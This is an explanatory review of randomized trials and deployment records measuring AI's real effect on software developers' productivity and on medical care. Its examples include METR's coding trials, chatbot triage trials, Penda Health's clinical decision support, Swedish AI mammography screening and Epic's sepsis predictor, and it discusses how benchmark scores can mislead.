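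In a Google study, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a more realistic task, which was to add a logging service to code they had not seen before. The code began as ten files with 474 lines, and the task was finished when all the tests passed. Half of the engineers could use three AI features in Google's code editor. They took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took.

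Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, after adjusting for seniority and the hours each engineer normally spent coding. The adjusted result was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase), although a simpler comparison was. The researchers acknowledge that they were evaluating their own company's tools.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest trial, a set of experiments covering the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, the companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. The paper estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests each developer completed per week by 26%.

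The standard error of that estimate is 10.3 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Another Accenture experiment ended early when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

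The 26% applies to developers who accepted the offer of Copilot, and many did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the effect of the offer by the difference in use that it caused. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, for example, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, which could easily have been due to chance, and raised use by an average of about 18 percentage points. The estimated effect on users was therefore 3.9 / 0.18, or roughly 22%. This standard method also magnifies the uncertainty, which is why the estimate was so imprecise even with thousands of people in the trial.

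| Trial | People | Work | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Recruited programmers | A simple web server | Time | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time | About 21% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their normal jobs | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source experts | Their own tasks in familiar projects | Time | 19% more |

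### Why the trials disagree

How well people knew the code is a likely reason for the difference. Google's engineers first had to work out how the code was organised, which made their task longer and gave the AI more time to save. METR's developers often knew what to change before they started. Better technology can't explain the difference, because METR's developers had the newest tools of the four groups and the worst result.

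Cui and colleagues found some support for this at Microsoft. Developers who had joined the company more recently completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for longer-serving developers, although the difference could be due to chance. In Google's trial, by contrast, more senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but this result was even less certain. Seniority is also only a rough measure of how well someone knows a particular piece of code, since a senior engineer may be new to it.

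Code in Google's trial also only had to pass the tests, whereas METR's developers normally had to satisfy another developer who reviewed their code. Checking AI output takes longer when it has to meet a reviewer's standard. The older tools may have had an advantage because a programmer can read one suggested line of code at a glance, while an agent's changes to several files may take half an hour to review.

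The number of pull requests is a less reliable measure than time on a task fixed in advance, because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. Company-wide counts of code have the same problem. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly higher share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. At Accenture, however, the success rate of attempts to compile code fell by 17%.

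If AI users worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each (1 / 1.26 = 0.79). That matches Google's estimate, but the intervals are wide, so the close match is partly luck. No single trial has varied familiarity, review standards and tools separately, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement each explains.

### The follow-up, and developers who refused to work without AI

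METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. They supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and said the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

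| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. The shift from +19% to −18% is uncertain because the returning group had only ten people and its interval overlaps the original one.

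The true time savings were probably larger. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

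Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts eight of them from 2 hours to 1.9 hours each, and the other two from 5 hours to 2. The total falls from 26 hours to 19.2, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the measured saving is only 5%.

A reanalysis supports the idea that AI helps more on the kinds of tasks that were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial time saving. If developers can partly tell where AI will help, it should save more time on the tasks they hold back for that reason than on those they submit.

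Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them time. Those in the first trial also liked using AI, even though it slowed them down. Some people may have turned down the study, or been less willing to do tedious tasks by hand, because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

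Some developers also ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken. If a task occupies an agent for two hours and its user for 20 minutes, only the 20 minutes matter for productivity. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

### How far to trust people's own estimates

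If developers won't work without AI, researchers can instead ask them how much it helps. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, students, founders and managers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked, in three ways, how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

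Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour. It would have taken ten hours by hand, so without AI they would not have made it. The speed gain is tenfold, but if the chart is only worth an hour of the researcher's time, the work is no more valuable than whatever they would otherwise have done in that hour.

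There are good reasons to doubt the size of the respondents' estimates. Looking back to March 2025, they gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at that time, which was in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the people and measures were different, but the trial's participants had misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

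METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information on another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show how much a typical respondent exaggerated.

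METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or too pessimistic. The sample was also far from random. Excluding METR's own staff and contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. Results based on people's opinions were mostly positive, while results from objective measurements and statistical tests were more often neutral or negative. Some of this difference may arise because different kinds of studies use different measures.

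People's estimates are therefore better evidence that they find AI useful than of how much time it saves. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate would not correct them, because that error comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. If a person's bias stays about the same, a rise in their estimates over time may be more informative than the estimates themselves. The survey can't test this yet because respondents gave their 2025 estimates from memory.

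### Comparing two models on one research task

In November 2026, METR tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone worked with AI, but participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned (further trained) an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

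This design avoids two problems that damaged the follow-up trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so its keenest users have less reason to refuse to take part, and everyone gets the same task, so nobody can hold any back. But the pilot compared a newer model with an older one, whereas the earlier trials compared people with AI to people without it. The 1.8 figure therefore can't be compared with the earlier +19% or −18% to measure progress, and it doesn't show how long the participants would have needed without AI.

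The task also differed from most of the work in METR's earlier trials, because participants had one clear number to improve and could check each change by running the script. In the break-even model, this is work that takes little time to review. A developer who has to read every line and satisfy a project's maintainers might gain much less from switching to the newer AI model.

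## Randomized trials with patients, clinicians and laboratory novices

Several randomized trials have tested whether the medical knowledge a model shows on exams reaches the people who use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache cannot test the answer the way the programmers in METR's last trial could, by running their script to see whether a change had helped.

### Near-perfect licensing scores

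The pass mark on MedQA, the medical licensing benchmark, is about 60%. GPT-4 was already near expert level on such exams in 2023. In a 2026 study of 500 MedQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% right, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. These three general-purpose models scored higher than two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate Expert AI (88.4%).

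Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the study is contested and that little independent evidence exists on whether either kind of model improves patients' health. Models also score lower when "none of the other answers" replaces the right option, but even after a large correction, the best models would still be well above the pass mark.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

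*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action in each. The five choices ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that each scenario could involve.

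The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

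| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

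People with a chatbot were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of these answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

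Working alone, the models scored 95% on naming the illness but averaged only 56.3% on choosing the course of action, which usually matters more to a patient. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The first three rows of the table show two separate drops for GPT-4o. The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by 29 percentage points when participants, rather than the researchers, described the scenario. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

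To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with a gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

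The models also made mistakes. Some gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones later in the conversation. One recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

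*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the failures mostly to the models' training, which it argues teaches a model to continue the text in front of it and to be helpful, but not to notice what is missing. In a benchmark, the examiner has already assembled the case, but real patients leave things out. This explanation fits the gallstones conversation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some users did add symptoms when a model asked a question, and better questions would not have helped the users who ignored a correct suggestion.

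### Why simulated patients did not predict the failures

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each scenario, talk to one of the three models and answer the two questions, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

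The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. For the course of action, the relationship was weak, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either right every time or wrong every time. Ten runs of GPT-4o simulate much the same patient each time. The instructions told it to use plain language and invent nothing, but they didn't tell it to forget a symptom or distrust the advice, as some of the real participants did.

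Exam questions predicted users' performance no better. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while under 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms and were not ill themselves. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The scenarios also covered common conditions, so the control group may have recognised some without help. A chatbot might have helped more with rarer illnesses.

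The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores are not evidence that they do. Researchers have designed at least one trial to test a newer model. According to a registry entry copied by Syfrah, it compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with DeepSeek alone, and with doctors. Participants guess first, before getting any help, so the researchers can see whose answers change.

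### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All of the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

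The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 2 to 30) because it comes from three runs through six cases.

If the 92% is roughly right, GPT-4 had an ability that the doctors did not manage to use. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as one reason. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while only eight of the 50 doctors used such models every week. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it gave points for evidence that a busy doctor might consider too obvious to write down.

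In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better way of working with the model would close the gap. They used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 other doctors and a customised GPT-4. The doctors had to paste the whole case into it. One group saw the model's opinion first, while the other wrote their own answers first and then got a summary of where they and the model disagreed.

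| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's opinion | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw it first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% to 90% |

Both gains were statistically significant, but the model's advice did not always help. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

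This is fairly good evidence that the problem in the first trial was how the model was used, not its ability. The evidence would be stronger with a separate control group, because the 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who later saw the model's opinion, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again. The customised model also offered five diagnoses and seven next steps when the form asked for three of each, which gave the doctors more to choose from.

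In both trials, someone else had already interviewed and examined the patient and written down the relevant details. Pasting in the whole case prevents missing information only if a complete case exists, and the members of the public in Bean's trial had to produce one themselves.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, found a way to use a model without relying on anyone to prompt it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's first AI tool gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In the second version, AI Consult, GPT-4o runs in the background, checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red alert before continuing but can ignore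 the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

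A more independent team, which still included some Penda staff, then ran a stricter trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or persistent symptoms.

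Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, with the caveat that it was not significant.

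The raw figures can favor one group and the adjusted figures the other because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Suppose treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 3% at another, and AI cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 2.4%. If 70% of the AI group's patients but only 30% of the control group's are at the second clinic, the overall failure rates are 1.9% with AI and 1.6% without. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

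The AI group's notes were clearly better. In a sample of 2,000 visits, an expert panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. But this doesn't necessarily mean the care was better, because a tool that checks the record will prompt clinicians to write down things they had already done or thought of, and graders who see only the record can't tell whether the care itself changed. Agweyu and colleagues also looked at specific decisions and found no significant change in antibiotic use for fever, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment for it.

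The clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. The panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. They did not have to ask AI Consult a question, but they still had to act on its answer, and many of the conversations in Bean's trial also failed at that step.

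### Breast screening in Sweden

The clearest benefit comes from a much narrower system. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. The main outcome, which took longer to measure, was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a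 ratio of 0.88, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that halving much of the radiologists' work did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them. Screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms.

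Finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Sánchez concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks but not in open-ended reasoning. He also cites a trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. His conclusion about open-ended reasoning is based only on Goh's trial, because he excluded preprints, including the one by Everett and colleagues. AI does not always help with well-defined tasks either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better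 with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In MASAI, the AI's output determined how many people read each mammogram, so part of the AI's benefit did not depend on radiologists trusting it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. Models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models also raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%.

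Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked independently on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, and the researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

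Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected about 19% of the group without language models to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

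The result is evidence against a very large benefit for novices with these models, but it does not show that there is none. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools or more practice could change it. A safety team that relied on the 5.2% alone could underestimate how much AI helps novices, while one that relied on the written tests could overestimate it.

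### Scenarios, decisions and outcomes

The medical trials measured different things, and each measure leaves out part of what matters to a patient.

| Trial | What it measured | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Answers to written scenarios | Real symptoms, and what people would then do |
| Goh and colleagues, Everett and colleagues | Doctors' written reasoning | Talking to and examining the patient |
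| Korom and colleagues | Mainly errors visible in clinicians' notes | Care that nobody wrote down |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Later effects, and small ones |
| MASAI | Cancers found and missed | Deaths and overdiagnosis |

Researchers can give the same scenario, with a known right answer, to hundreds of people. This let Bean and colleagues separate the model's knowledge from what users told it and how they used its replies. Trials in clinics seldom allow this because nobody knows the right answer for certain. But scenarios can't show whether better answers improve patients' health.

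Patient outcomes answer that question directly, but bad outcomes are rare in ordinary clinics, so a trial needs a great many patients. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients per group, or 146,000 in all. A trial like Penda's would need even more, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. MASAI could get a clear answer on cancer detection partly because it had more than ten times as many participants as the Penda trial.

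New models also come out faster than large trials can finish. The Penda trial ended in July 2025 and its results appeared in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. A tool like AI Consult can run on any model, so a clinic could switch to a newer one and repeat the cheaper measurements, such as how often clinicians follow good advice. If they still followed it only about 20% of the time, a more accurate model would have little chance to help patients.

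## Records from hospitals and companies that deployed AI

A trial would have needed about 140,000 patients to detect a small benefit at Penda's clinics. Hospitals and companies that already use AI collect records on that scale during normal work. These records cover ordinary conditions, including blurred photographs and busy staff, and can span years of a tool's use.

Records don't show what would have happened without the AI. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Faster treatment may have saved lives, but the study didn't randomly assign which alerts got a quick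 response, and wards that answer alerts quickly may also be better staffed.

Results may be disappointing because an AI tool is less accurate than its developer claimed or because it receives inputs unlike those in its tests. In both cases, the test score overestimated how well the tool would work in use. But a tool can also work as well as its score suggests and still bring little improvement because another step in the workflow is slow.

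### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually measure such a model by its area under the curve, or AUC. If they pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, then

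AUC = probability that the patient with sepsis has the higher risk score.

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all cases. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received prompt antibiotics.

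Much of the gap arose because Epic and a University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A model can do well on Epic's definition by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so the dispute is about construct validity.

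*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later evaluation that supports this explanation. The model's reported success rate fell from 87% to 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it could use only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned a shortcut, like the X-ray model that detected chest drains.

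Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent checks of the first version of the Epic sepsis model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

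Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running in the background.

| AUC | Epic's figure | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
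| Version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 (Michigan, 2021); 0.65 to 0.84 (four health systems, 2026) |
| Version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 (four health systems, 2026) |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time the independent results agreed with Epic's. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

An AUC can still overstate how useful the model is on a ward. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone its predictions, so it could not influence treatment. Its AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis it had been trained to predict. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank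 someone with a sprained ankle, for example, as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Version 2's score was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The score did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotics. Version 2 therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but it may still depend on them somewhat.

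False alarms are still common. At a setting where version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged in the four health systems had sepsis. Neither study tested whether the alerts helped patients survive.

### Photographs of eyes and lungs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Google developed a system to detect it in photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to judge.

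In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Many nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

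Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but a test that uses only clear images doesn't count the patients who get no answer. If a system correctly reads 95% of clear photographs but rejects 21% of all photographs, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of patients (0.79 × 0.95). The system may match its test score on the images it accepts and still be much less useful than people would expect from that score.

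A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had better results, with 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Accuracy alone is a weak measure here, since a system that cleared everyone would also be right about most patients. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how safe the system would be without that check.

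Poor images still reduced accuracy in newer work. Mirugwe cites a 2025 study of an algorithm that had detected 87% of retinopathy cases in validation but detected 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. In the worst setting, it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy people. The clinics' cameras took lower-quality pictures than those used in validation, which explains part of the drop.

Models for detecting COVID-19 in chest scans had more basic faults. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers that had appeared between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 62 passed a quality screen, and judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from young children, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. The review covered published models,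 not their use in hospitals, but it shows why a hospital should not have relied on their scores. Mirugwe cites 2024 research that found similar shortcuts in popular chest X-ray models, which had learned to predict patients' race, sex and age and used them as cues to disease.

Recalls are another source of evidence. By November 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 AI medical devices, and Mirugwe reports that 60 of them were later recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors. The share with serious faults could be higher, because someone has to notice a fault before a company recalls the device.

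### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their rate of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from before and after the announcement. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

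AI probably did not cause the whole increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate the general trend:

effect = (adopters' output after / before) / (colleagues' output after / before).

If adopters went from 20 pull requests to 36 (1.8 times) while their colleagues went from 20 to 24 (1.2 times), the estimated effect would be 1.8 / 1.2, or 1.5 times. The main estimate was 1.46 times, compared with the raw increase of 2.09 times. The effect's size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

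Adopting AI raised output by about 12% at first, and most of the gain came with months of use, so a short trial might have detected only the initial increase. Output rose by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts down in large, long-established projects.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is not evidence against slower damage, because developers don't undo every bad change and some faults take years to appear.

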